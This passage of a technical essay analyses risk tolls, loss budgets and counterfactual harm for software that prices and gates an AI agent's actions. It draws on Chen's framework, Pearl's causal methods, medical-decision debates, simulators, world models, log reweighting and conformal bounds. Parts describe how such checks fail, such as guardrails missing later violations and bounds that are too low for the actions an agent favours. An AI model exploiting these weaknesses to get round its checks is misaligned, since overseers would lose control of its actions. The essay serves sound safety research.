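The totals are equal because of arithmetic, and would be equal even if the price formula had nothing to do with risk. For the prices to reflect risk, Chen must also assume that the software can observe the exposure, attribute it to the right boundary and update it before pricing the next action. If two agents each propose a step of 500 at the same moment and the software prices both from zero, it collects 500 instead of 1,000. Chen's experimental software prevents agents that share a boundary from spending the same reserve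 twice.

The theorem also assumes that, apart from circumstances outside the boundary, the distribution of losses depends only on the running total and not on how it was reached. This is often untrue. Engineers commonly install a new release on half of the servers and check for problems before installing it on the rest, because this is safer than doing everything at once. The formula assigns 1,000 to the completed release either way. The staged release gets a lower figure, 250, only if the first half goes badly and the engineers stop there.

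Tolls calculated directly from the original formula don't always add up like this. Suppose the agent wants to drop two tables, and there is a 2% chance that a forgotten program needs both, in which case deleting each table would cost $10,000. Nobody learns anything between the two deletions. Dropping both tables scores about $12,180 on the entropic measure with γ = 0.0005, and taking the default both times scores $200, a difference of $11,980.

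The continuation policy affects the total toll for a series of actions as well as the toll for each one. If the policy has the agent take the default for the second table, the first deletion has a toll of about $2,650. If the agent then proposes to drop the second table anyway, that deletion has a toll of about $9,330, which brings the total to $11,980. But if the policy has the agent drop the second table whatever happens to the first, each deletion has a toll of about $9,330. The total is then nearly $18,700, because each toll includes the danger of losing both tables together.

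### A budget for extra risk

Chen's budget rule uses an upper estimate of the toll because calculating the exact toll for every action would take too long. The agent starts with a budget, and before each action the software compares the estimate with what is left. If the estimate is no more than what is left, the software allows the action and subtracts the estimate from the budget. Otherwise it blocks the action, imposes the default or asks a person.

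Suppose the budget is $6,000 and the agent wants to drop three unrelated tables, each with a true toll of $2,647 and an upper estimate of $3,000. The software allows the first two, whose upper estimates use up the budget, and refuses the third. The true tolls of the two allowed actions add up to about $5,293.

Chen's proof follows the same steps. The software never subtracts more than is left in the budget, so the upper estimates for all allowed actions add up to no more than the starting budget. If every estimate is at least as high as the true toll, the sum of the true tolls also stays within that budget, counting negative tolls as zero.

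The difficult assumption is that all the estimates are high enough at the same time, with a stated probability such as 95%. It isn't sufficient for each estimate to be high enough 95% of the time, because with 100 actions and independent errors, they would all be high enough only about 0.6% of the time. The estimates are inputs to the proof, and their quality depends on the data and methods used to produce them.

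Even when the guarantee holds, the company can lose more than its $6,000 budget. There is about a 4% chance that at least one of the two dropped tables was needed, in which case the company loses $10,000 or more. The rule limits the sum of the prices for risk, and a price of $2,647 for a possible loss of $10,000 is not meant to cover that loss in full.

### A budget for losses

Chen's companion paper has a different guarantee, which does concern losses. An allowed action's incremental loss is the loss with the action minus the loss that the default would have caused in the same case. For each allowed action, the software sets aside a reserve that must cover this difference with high probability, given everything that has happened so far. The contract allows each action a small chance of failure, and these chances may add up to no more than a fixed total.

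If the total allowed chance of a shortfall is 5% and the contract divides it equally among 20 actions, each reserve can have at most a 0.25% chance of falling short. The chance that at least one of the 20 falls short is at most the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the failures are related. So there is at least a 95% chance that every reserve is sufficient, in which case the incremental losses up to any point in the sequence add up to no more than the reserves up to that point.

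For the table, the incremental loss is −$100 with probability 98% and $9,900 with probability 2%. A reserve that may fail only 0.25% of the time must therefore be at least $9,900, so the $6,000 budget would not allow even one deletion. If the contract permitted a 2% chance of failure for this action, a reserve of zero would be enough. The $2,647 toll is too small for the 0.25% limit and more than the 2% limit requires, so a reserve that satisfies one guarantee need not satisfy the other.

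The 5% also means different things in the two guarantees. In the budget for extra risk, it is the chance that the software has underestimated the extra risk of some action. In the budget for losses, it is the chance that some action causes a loss larger than its reserve, which can happen even if the software has every probability exactly right. Good outcomes don't restore either budget, so a deletion that proves harmless still uses up its reserve.

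### Why the agent's overall results may not improve

Neither guarantee shows that the company ends up better off. Chen considers a stronger claim, that charging tolls would make losses above any given amount no more likely, and says this is not always true. Besides the lack of safer alternatives, Chen gives two reasons. An agent that takes tolls into account may change its behaviour in a way that does more harm elsewhere, if what it is rewarded for tends to accompany large losses. Also, making each step less risky on its own may not make the whole sequence less risky.

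The order in which actions arrive can also decide whether a safety margin blocks a useful action such as the earlier rollback. By the entropic measure with γ = 0.0005, the rollback's extra risk is about −$1,727, so with a margin of $3,000 it needs a reserve of about $1,273. Suppose the company's budget is $4,000. If the agent drops a table first, that uses $3,000 and leaves too little for the rollback. If the rollback comes first, the software allows it and then blocks the table drop, which had little value. Both sequences stay within the budget, and Chen's guarantee applies to both.

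## Does the comparison need to know what would have happened in the same case?

Chen calls the toll counterfactual, but in Pearl's terms it is the difference between the risks of two interventions. It depends only on the separate loss distributions of the action and the default, so it stays the same whether the two would go wrong in the same cases or in different ones.

Suppose an agent finds that a monthly billing job has stopped. It can rerun the job immediately, or record a proposal and leave an engineer to rerun it in the evening. Either way, each customer has a 10% chance of receiving a wrong invoice, which costs $100, and there are no other costs. The same customers might receive wrong invoices whenever the job runs, because their tax details are outdated. Or an immediate rerun might produce wrong invoices for customers who are still changing their orders, while an evening rerun produces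 them for a different 10%, whose discounts expire at noon.

If outdated tax details are to blame, rerunning the job at once never leaves a customer worse off than waiting. In the other situation, it leaves 10% of customers worse off and spares another 10% a wrong invoice. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) introduces a measure that captures this difference, called expected harm. It is the average amount by which the action leaves people worse off than the default would have, counting zero for anyone who is no worse off.

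| | Same customers | Unrelated | Different customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reruns would go wrong | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Only the immediate rerun would go wrong | 0% | 9% | 10% |
| Extra risk of the immediate rerun | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Expected harm of the immediate rerun | $0 | $9 | $10 |

The two reruns have identical distributions, so the extra risk is zero under expected loss, the entropic measure and any other risk measure that depends only on the probabilities of the losses.

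Let p be the probability that both reruns would go wrong for the same customer. It can't exceed 10%, the probability that either one goes wrong, and it can't be negative. The probability of harm is 10% − p, so it can be anything from 0 to 10%. If the action goes wrong with probability α and the default with probability δ, the general limits, which statisticians call Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, are

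max(0, α − δ) ≤ probability of harm ≤ min(α, 1 − δ).

The company can use a randomised experiment to measure α and δ as precisely as it likes, but it can't measure p this way, because each customer's job runs either at once or in the evening, never both.

Expected loss doesn't show this because the average difference between two losses always equals the difference between their averages. One customer's $100 loss from the immediate rerun cancels another's $100 gain. For other risk measures, the risk of the difference isn't the same as the difference between the risks. Applying the entropic measure with γ = 0.01 to the case-by-case difference gives $0 if the same customers are affected and about $10.30 if different ones are. The toll, which subtracts one entropic figure from the other, is zero either way.

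The problem did not arise for the deletion with a $10,000 loss, because recording that proposal always cost $100. When the loss on one side of the comparison is certain, the two separate distributions determine the joint distribution of the losses.

### Where Chen compares losses case by case

Some parts of Chen's system require more information than the toll does. In the experimental paper, the reserve Chen sets aside for each action has to cover the difference between the two losses in the same case. If the reserve for the immediate rerun is allowed to fall short at most 5% of the time, the company needs no reserve when both reruns fail for the same customers, but $100 per customer when they fail for different ones.

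A company that doesn't know which is true can set aside enough to cover the action's own loss. Losses in Chen's framework are never negative, so the increment, which is the action's loss minus the default's, can't exceed the action's loss. This reserve is safe whatever p is, but it may be much larger than necessary.

The mathematical paper also compares losses case by case when it explains why permission to take an irreversible action should carry a positive premium. Chen's proof assumes that, under at least one plausible model, the action's loss is never smaller than the default's and is sometimes larger by a fixed amount. Even the table deletion doesn't meet this condition, because a harmless deletion costs nothing and asking an engineer costs $100. Its premium can still be positive, as the earlier figure of $2,647 shows, but this proof doesn't establish that.

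### What a simulator assumes

A simulator can run the same case twice, once with the agent's action and once with the default, so it seems to solve the problem. Chen's software fixes the simulator's random numbers so that the same action in the same state always gets the same estimate, which lets an auditor reproduce a decision. A programmer might also use the same random numbers for the action and its default. This usually makes the estimated difference in average loss less noisy.

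But sharing random numbers creates a link between the two losses that may not exist in the world. Suppose a simulator draws a number between 0 and 1 for each customer. In one version of the simulator, the immediate rerun and the evening rerun both fail when the number is below 0.1. In another, the immediate rerun fails when the number is below 0.1 and the evening rerun fails when it is above 0.9. Each rerun has a 10% failure rate in both versions, so they fit any experiment equally well. But the expected harm is $0 in the first version and $10 in the second.

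The assumption is easier to defend if the simulator represents the actual causes of the errors. If it includes customers' tax details and unfinished orders, someone who knows the billing system can check whether those cause the errors, and the overlap follows from those causes. This check isn't possible if the simulator represents failure as a single random number.

### Abduction, action and prediction

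Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question starts from a structural causal model and has three steps. The first, abduction, uses what actually happened to update the probabilities of the model's random influences. The second, called action, replaces the equation for the agent's action, as the do-operator does. The third, prediction, calculates the outcome using the new action and the updated probabilities.

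Richens and colleagues give a medical example that shows why the first step matters. Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so a trial would show no difference between them.

Suppose a patient has died after treatment 2. By abduction, the treatment must have killed this patient, because in the model it always either cures or kills. If a patient's reaction to the drug is unrelated to the severity of the disease, the death doesn't change the 50% probability that the disease would have been fatal. The action step removes the treatment, and the prediction is a 50% chance of survival. If a patient died after treatment 1, abduction instead implies that the treatment had no effect and the disease was fatal,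 so this patient would have died anyway.

Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would otherwise have lived, so its expected harm is 0.1 lives per patient. Treatment 1's expected harm is zero. A doctor can calculate both figures before treating anyone by averaging over the possible outcomes. A check on an agent's actions could do the same if it had a full causal model. Chen's toll is interventional because of what it compares, not just because the software calculates it before the action.

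### Harm as a separate cost

Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus the default's. For example, if treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and harms none, while treatment 2 saves 40% and harms 10%, anyone who cares only about the survival rate will be indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract an extra penalty of λ times the expected harm, where λ expresses how much worse it is to cause a loss than to fail to prevent one.

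This differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can make a trade that adds $10 to the return for certain, cancel the investment and give her $80 back, or multiply the investment by up to 20. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies it by 20. One that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. One that penalises harm never reduces Alice's expected return.

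In this example, Chen's toll resembles the penalty on variance. If we count a lower return as a loss and use the entropic measure with γ = 0.01, the extra risk relative to leaving the investment alone is −$30 for cancelling and −$10 for the trade, so Chen's software would charge nothing for either. Yet cancelling has an expected harm of about $51, because it costs Alice money whenever the market does well.

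Training an AI system to treat deaths after treatment 2 as worse than deaths after treatment 1 avoids the need for counterfactuals, but only until conditions change. If a new version of treatment 1 sometimes kills patients and a new version of treatment 2 merely fails to help some of them, the system will prefer the wrong treatment. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome, there is some change in the environment after which pursuing it leads to needless harm, even if the system retrains. Harm is needless if another action would have had at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. The theorem applies when there are a default and at least two other actions, and none of them has a worst outcome at least as good as another's best.

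The proof shows that such a change is possible, not that it is likely. It also relies on the paper's definition of harm, which Beckers and colleagues object to because it never counts a default action as harmful. Avoiding the problem requires a causal model that cannot be learned from data alone.

To see how much the penalty might matter, the researchers used a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to the combined results of randomised trials. The model predicts how much a daily dose reduces symptoms and allows for variation in the response. They measured harm against taking no drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and a penalty of λ = 100 lowered the best dose to 17.3 mg. Small reductions from 19.3 mg greatly reduced expected harm. One lower dose cut it by 90% and gave up only 2% of the effect, and another cut it by 50% and gave up 0.2%.

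These are calculations within a model, and the study gave no patients the lower doses. The trials show how patients responded to the doses they took. The model's equations determine how the same patient would have responded without the drug, and they use the same random influences at every dose. The 90% figure therefore depends on the same kind of assumption as shared random numbers in a simulator.

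### Should counterfactual harm affect the decision?

Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized decision making*, argue that the comparison should take into account what would have happened in the same case. They describe a trial in which 10% of patients die both in the group given a drug and in the group not given it. The drug may have no effect on who dies, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If it also relieves pain, everyone would want it in the first situation, but only people in great pain might accept the risk in the second.

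They also show that records of what people choose for themselves can help tell such situations apart. In their main example, 49% of men given a drug in a trial survive, compared with 21% of those not given it. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the drug and 30% avoid it, and 70% of each group survive.

Men who choose the drug and survive make up 0.7 × 70% = 49% of all men. But only 49% survive when everyone takes the drug, so the men who would have avoided it must all die if they take it. Similarly, men who avoid the drug and survive make up 21% of all men. Only 21% survive when no one takes the drug, so the men who would have chosen it must all die without it.

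| Men | Share of all men | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Would avoid the drug | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 49% | 21% |

The drug would save 49% of men and kill 21%. Women have almost the same trial results, and 70% of them also choose the drug, but only 27% of those who choose it survive. By the same reasoning, the drug would save 28% of women and kill none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take the drug without hesitation, while men have a difficult decision. The calculation assumes that people respond to the drug the same way whether they chose it or a trial assigned it to them.

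Dawid and Senn, in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023, revised 2025), call this approach "dangerously misguided". They defend ordinary decision theory, which compares what is likely to happen under each option. By that standard, a man who knows only the trial results should take the drug, because his chance of survival is 49% with it and 21% without it. If he counted a death caused by the drug as more than 49/21, or about 2.3, times as bad as a death it prevents, he would refuse it and more than halve his chance of survival. Sarvet and Stensrud, in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), likewise point out that across a whole population, when the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to counterfactual harm will in general lead to more deaths.

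In their later reply to Mueller and Pearl, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) point out that an interventional analysis can also use the men's own inclinations. The drug lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would choose it and raises the rate by 70 points among men who would avoid it. A doctor can therefore ask men what they would prefer and treat the two groups differently, without considering what would have happened to any individual. If every man followed his own inclination, 70% would survive.

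They prove that this agreement is general. Whenever the data show that some people suffer counterfactual harm, the data also show that treatment raises the death rate in at least one of the groups, and vice versa. The proof requires two treatments, two possible outcomes, and trial and non-trial data from comparable populations. It also requires that people outside the trial get the treatment they intend to get, and that the analysis takes that intention into account.

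The two analyses agree only on whether harm is detected. In the trial where 10% of patients die in each group, neither analysis detects harm, but the drug may still kill 10% of patients. Two people could accept the theorem and still disagree about whether to take that risk. The theorem's conditions also exclude a loss measured in dollars, unless the company first reduces it to two outcomes. For an agent, the recorded proposal counts as its intention, so a company can compare reruns and defaults separately for cases where the agent proposed each one.

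Other critics doubt that a preference for avoiding counterfactual harm makes sense. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine a choice between two guns, one with a 1/6 chance of killing you and the other with a 1/7 chance. Suppose you get one point for choosing the more dangerous gun when only the safer one would have killed you, and half a point for choosing the safer gun when only the more dangerous one would have. If the two results are independent, the more dangerous gun scores 0.119 on average and the safer one 0.071, so the rule favors the gun more likely to kill you. The result depends on how often both guns would have killed the same person, which is unknown. If everyone killed by the safer gun would also have been killed by the other, the rule would favor the safer gun.

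Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same scoring can be reasonable elsewhere. Suppose 5/6 of defendants avoid a new arrest if a judge releases them without bail, and 6/7 do if the judge requires cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to harm caused by the court. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided the objects of choice include what would have happened under the alternatives. The proof shows that the preferences are consistent, but not that a company should adopt them.

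Choices can still be inconsistent when the alternative changes from one comparison to the next. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three hypothetical options for tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half. Yet weak antibiotics do worse than no treatment for at least two-thirds. A doctor who switches whenever the new option helps at least as many patients as it harms would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. The rule counts how many patients are worse off, but not how much worse off they are. Scoring every option against the same default would prevent this kind of cycle. Chen's contracts fix the defaults in advance, but the default depends on the action, so two options for the same task may have different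 defaults.

The most useful result for a check that compares an action with a single default comes from *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025), which studies losses that depend on what would have happened under every option. The paper assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. Under that assumption, the data can determine the expected loss only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. With just two options, such a loss always ranks decision rules the same way as some ordinary loss that ignores counterfactuals. Expected harm isn't a sum of this kind, because it depends on both outcomes together.

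When a company is choosing between an action and one default, counterfactual losses give it no new ranking unless it makes assumptions that its data cannot test. With three or more options, such as rolling back, recording a proposal or checking the database first, even a measurable counterfactual loss can give a ranking that no ordinary loss reproduces. For example, a judge might add a penalty for detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble under supervision.

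A company may still have good reason to care more about losses it causes than about losses it fails to prevent, because customers may sue over the losses it causes. An ordinary comparison can count these legal costs as part of the loss from acting, and the company can estimate them from past disputes. The comparison leaves out any moral objection to causing harm. A company that wants to act on that objection should report the whole range of expected harm, here $0 to $10, instead of one figure from a simulator.

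### Assigning blame after a loss

Once a customer has received a wrong invoice, the insurer may want to know whether the invoice would have been correct if the agent had waited. The probability that the default would have avoided the loss is the share of the action's failures in which the default would have succeeded. In the billing example, this is (10% − p)/10%, which can be anything from 0 to 100%, so even a perfect measurement of the extra risk would not show who was to blame.

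The range is narrower when the default is much safer. If the evening rerun went wrong for only 1% of customers, at most a tenth of the customers harmed by the immediate rerun would also have been harmed by the evening one, so waiting would have prevented at least 90% of the failures. More generally, the probability that the default would have prevented a given loss is at least 1 − δ/α, which exceeds 50% whenever the action more than doubles the chance of a loss. Experimental data could then be enough to settle a claim under a "more likely than not" standard.

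Past outcomes can also inform the next decision. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, discuss a Mr. B, who survived a disease without taking a certain drug and wonders how safe it would be to start. They measure his risk by the probability that someone who survived without the drug would have died with it. One could instead treat his survival as part of his medical history and ask what a future dose is likely to do to people with that history. Chen's toll is an example of the second approach, since it depends on everything that has happened so far. The two approaches give the same answer only if a person reacts to the drug the same way now as before.

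To settle a claim, the insurer needs evidence about the particular case, such as the customer's tax details and order history at the time of each possible rerun. Waiting would not have helped if the tax details were out of date all day, but it probably would have helped if the customer was changing an order when the agent reran the job and had finished by the evening.

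## Where do the probabilities come from?

The examples so far assumed their probabilities, such as the 2% chance that a program still needs a table that looks unused. A real check has to estimate them before the agent acts. Chen names three possible sources: a sandbox simulator, a causal model of the environment, and logs of past behaviour.

### Running the action in a copy

A sandbox is an isolated copy of the systems an agent works on. To estimate the loss from a deletion, the company drops the table in the copy, lets the scheduled programs run to the end of the period and adds up the loss. It then restores the copy and does the same with the default. Customers and engineers are unpredictable, so a simulator draws their behaviour at random and runs both actions many times. For each action, the share of runs that end in a given loss is an estimate of the probability of that loss.

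The simulation is reliable for the software it copies. If the payroll program fails in an exact copy because the table is missing, the real one should fail too. But the company has to make assumptions about everything outside the copy, such as how quickly engineers respond or whether a supplier's system reads the table over the internet. If the copy leaves out the supplier, every run will look harmless, and extra runs won't reveal the mistake. The company would find it only by comparing simulated losses with real ones for actions it carried out.

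A sandbox that runs only the next step can also miss what happens later. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded agents from 0 to 100 on how well they kept to limits on tools, resources and information. An agent based on the model Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8 without a check and 84.7 when the researchers ran its proposed actions in a sandbox first, but violations still occurred later in the tasks. The toll counts losses to the end of the period, so a simulator has to follow the agent until then.

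### Predicting the result

Some systems are impossible to copy, such as a bank's payment service. The company then needs a model of how they respond, which Chen writes as

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), ξ(t)).

A function f gives the state after a step from the state before it, the action and random influences ξ. The calculation is the same as in a sandbox, except that f replaces the copied software. Engineers can write f themselves if they know the rules. Otherwise they can train a model, often a language model, to predict the next state. Researchers call this a world model.

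A trained model has to be accurate about mistakes, which may be rare in its data. *MLE-World* (2026), a system that predicts the output of machine-learning programs before they run, keeps failed runs in its training data because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on buggy programs.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models' predictions with the real results of 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a fund management system. Each model received the complete starting state and the tool's source code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data.

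| Changes the call makes | Number of calls | Resulting state exactly right (worst to best model) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22–50% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% |

The scoring is strict, because one wrong timestamp makes the whole predicted state wrong and no model can know the exact time of execution in advance. But the models also overlooked side effects, and many predicted no change for calls that changed five or more things. For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong state predictions with at least three changes came with a perfectly predicted reply, so comparing only the replies would have missed these errors. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the figures may understate what current models can do.

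In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) compared 2,170 predictions with real output from terminals, websites, phones and other tools, using another language model to grade each prediction. The team's own world model averaged 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. These grades measure overall resemblance, not the percentage of correct predictions. Predictions scored lowest on factual content, even though details that existed before the agent started, such as old files, only had to look plausible. Whether a forgotten report uses a table is one of those details, so a high grade would be little evidence about whether dropping the table is safe.

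Simulated tools may be good enough for coarser questions, such as whether an agent completed its task. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model judged this from a record of tool calls. It correctly identified 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools, and 87.5% of failures with either.

The direction of an error matters for the toll. *MCP-Persona* (2026) describes a baseline simulator that imposed nonexistent restrictions and rejected valid inputs. If such a simulator wrongly predicts that a deletion will fail, it will make the deletion look harmless. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026; neither is Hao-Hsuan Chen) found the opposite error in a text-based household game, where the small model Llama-8B predicted success for 86% of the actions that failed. A similar error about the default, such as predicting that a proposal will reach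 an engineer when it won't, would make the default look too safe.

The same experiment tested whether predictions help a model choose between actions. Over 1,590 decisions, showing a model the true result of each option raised the share of best choices by 8 to 11 percentage points. Showing it its own predictions changed its score by at most 1.2 points, but predictions from the larger Qwen-27B improved Llama-8B's choices by 5 points. An agent's forecast of its own action's result may therefore add little to a check, and a better-informed model or a real test should add more.

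Good results don't prove that the predictions behind them are right. Over whole games, Qwen-27B's predictions raised its success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, although two thirds of the objects it expected to find were not there. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions in one test, the agent's safety score rose to 90.1, but its score for completing tasks was 13.7, compared with 82.4 when the predictions were unchanged.

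Overall accuracy can mislead too. If 20 steps in 1,000 are dangerous, a model that never gives a warning is 98% accurate. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded agent runs and found that models with high accuracy often still missed violations. Several models missed many more violations when they had to look further ahead. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, likewise found that language models predict the next state of a computer well but do much worse over a full procedure. If a model is right about each step 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 20 steps in a row right only 36% of the time.

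### Reweighting a log

Logs record what happened in the real system, so nobody has to build a copy of it. The difficulty is that the agent chose its actions for a reason. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to cases in which the agent did something unusual for the circumstances. For n cases, the estimated loss from always taking action a is

(1/n) × Σ Lᵢ / p(a | zᵢ).

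The sum covers the cases in which the agent took a. Lᵢ is the loss in case i, and p(a | zᵢ) is the probability that the agent would take a in circumstances zᵢ.

In the earlier log of 10,000 faulty releases, the agent rolled back on 90% of stressed servers and 10% of healthy ones. Each rollback on a stressed server counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 cases, and each rollback on a healthy server counts as 1/0.1, or 10 cases. The 180 outages after rollbacks on stressed servers become 200, and the 8 on healthy servers become 80, for a total of 280 outages in 10,000 cases, or 2.8%. Under the default, there were 40 outages on stressed servers and 144 on healthy ones, which become 40/0.1 + 144/0.9 = 560 outages, or 5.6%. Adjusting for server condition gave the same figures. Both methods need a log that includes every confounder.

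Weighting also needs overlap, meaning that the agent must sometimes have taken each action in each kind of circumstance. Suppose it had rolled back on all 2,000 stressed servers. The estimate for rollbacks would still be 2.8%, but every recorded default would come from a healthy server. The 144 outages after those defaults would be weighted up to 160, so the formula would give 1.6% for the default when the true figure is 5.6%. The default would look safer than rolling back because the stressed servers would add nothing to its total. No weight can fix this, because the weight for a default on a stressed server would be 1/0.

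A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each case. This is the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative. In the original log, the 7,400 defaults have an effective sample size of about 3,460, because 200 of them have such large weights. In the log without overlap, all 7,200 defaults have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 7,200, which is higher than in the original log even though the estimate is worthless.

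Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found a similar problem when they used one language model's logged answers to evaluate others. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but the weighted estimates still picked the better of two systems only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The log contained too few answers of the kind the new systems typically gave. Landesberg and Narayan think weighting may still work for choosing among a few tools, which is closer to an agent's choice between a rollback and a proposal.

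Long tasks make weighting harder because the weights for each step are multiplied together. If a new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded steps, that record gets a weight of 1,024. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) propose a learned world model instead, because such weights grow exponentially with the length of the task. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates a coaching agent's choice of tools one turn at a time and does not claim to give an unbiased long-run estimate.

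The toll can avoid much of this difficulty because it changes only one action. If the continuation policy is the logged agent's behaviour, only that action needs a weight. But if the company has since installed a different model, every later step needs a weight too.

### Bounds for a missing confounder

When a confounder is missing from the log, the company can calculate a range instead of a single estimate. On the 2,000 stressed servers, the agent's 1,800 rollbacks led to 180 outages. Rollbacks in the other 200 cases could have led to anywhere from 0 to 200 more. Rolling back every time would therefore give an outage rate between 180/2,000 and 380/2,000, or 9% to 19%. The same reasoning gives a much wider range for the default, 2% to 92%, because the log has only 200 examples of it.

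*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) credits Robins, Manski and Pearl with showing that data without interventions can give useful bounds. In the earlier example with the unrecorded database change, the true rates of 14% for rolling back and 12% for the default both lie within the ranges.

The bounds are very wide because they rest on so few assumptions. Rolling back could be anything from 83 percentage points better than the default to 17 points worse. With two options and no further assumptions, the range for the difference is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so the company can't tell from it which option is safer. To bound losses in dollars, the company also has to assume a maximum loss.

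Narrower bounds need an assumption about how strong the missing confounder could be. Suppose the company assumes that rollbacks in the 200 unseen cases would have led to outages at between half and twice the rate in the log. The range shrinks to between 9.5% and 11%. The true rate of 14% is outside this range because rollbacks would have led to outages in half of the unseen cases, five times the recorded rate. The company can report how the range changes as it replaces the factor of two with other values, and ask the engineers which values are realistic.

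### How many clean trials a rare loss needs

A rare loss may never appear in the data, even if the simulator is perfect or the log has no missing confounders. If a loss has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a loss give a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. To show that a loss happens less than once in 10,000 cases, the company needs about 30,000 trials without a loss. If one trial ends in a loss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 47,000 trials.

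The number of trials needed depends greatly on the risk measure. Suppose dropping a table costs either nothing or $50,000, and the default costs $100. For the expected loss from dropping it to be below $100, the chance of damage has to be below 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 trials without damage to show. For the entropic measure with γ = 0.0005 to be below $100, the chance would have to be below about 7 in 10 trillion, which would take more than four trillion such trials. No company can run that many, so a low entropic price for such an action has to rest on assumptions about how the damage could happen.

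Trials must also be independent. If the company tests 30,000 deletions on 100 databases, and the danger depends mainly on how each database is set up, it has closer to 100 independent trials, which give a bound of 3%. Runs without a loss in a simulator bound the loss rate only in that simulator.

Testing safeguards separately can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a deletion does damage only if an automatic search misses a program that uses the table and the backup then fails. About 370 trials without a failure are enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the search fails at most once in 100 cases. Another 370 can show the same for the backup. Together, these results show with 95% confidence that the probability of damage is at most 1 in 10,000. But the company has to test the backup in cases where the search has failed, because one cause, such as an outdated list of databases,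 may make both fail.

### Turning past errors into an upper bound

Chen proposes setting the software's safety margin by conformal prediction, a method that uses the size of past errors. Suppose the company has 19 earlier cases in which it knows both the estimate and the true value, and the largest amount by which the true value exceeded the estimate was $400. If the new estimate is $200, the upper bound is $600.

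This bound is high enough with 95% probability if the new case is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that the 20 cases were equally likely to come in any order. The new error then has a 1-in-20 chance of being the largest. For a failure probability of α and n past errors, the general rule is to sort the errors from smallest to largest and add the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, to the new estimate. The guarantee holds for any kind of model, even one with poor estimates, but poor estimates make the margin larger.

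The method needs more past errors when the permitted failure rate is lower. A limit of 0.25% per action, as in the earlier budget for losses, requires at least 399 past errors.

A valid bound can still miss all the losses that matter. Suppose 2% of deletions cost $50,000, the rest cost nothing, and the software always predicts zero. With plenty of past cases, the 95% conformal bound is also zero. This bound is too low for every damaging deletion, yet it is still valid because those are only 2% of cases, and a 95% bound can be too low in up to 5%.

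The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 10% of tables hold financial data and the bound is too low for half of those, the overall failure rate can still be 5%. Chen's budget for losses requires a stronger guarantee, because its probabilities depend on everything that has happened so far, including what the agent has learned about the table. Chen has not yet checked this stronger condition on cases the software has not used before.

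The true values for past cases are also hard to find, because the company never sees both losses in the same case. Chen plans to use audited replays of past actions for a later version of the bound. A margin based on replays can correct for the difference between a quick estimate and a replay, but not for the difference between a replay and the real world.

### When the agent responds to the bound

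The guarantee can also fail when the bound influences which actions the agent takes. Suppose the bounds are too low for 50 of 1,000 proposals, and the software allows the 200 proposals with the lowest bounds. A proposal is more likely to be allowed if its bound is too low. If 40 of the 50 are allowed, the bounds are too low for 20% of the allowed actions, compared with 5% of all proposals. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the same danger in planning, where optimisation can favour actions whose predicted outcomes are too optimistic.

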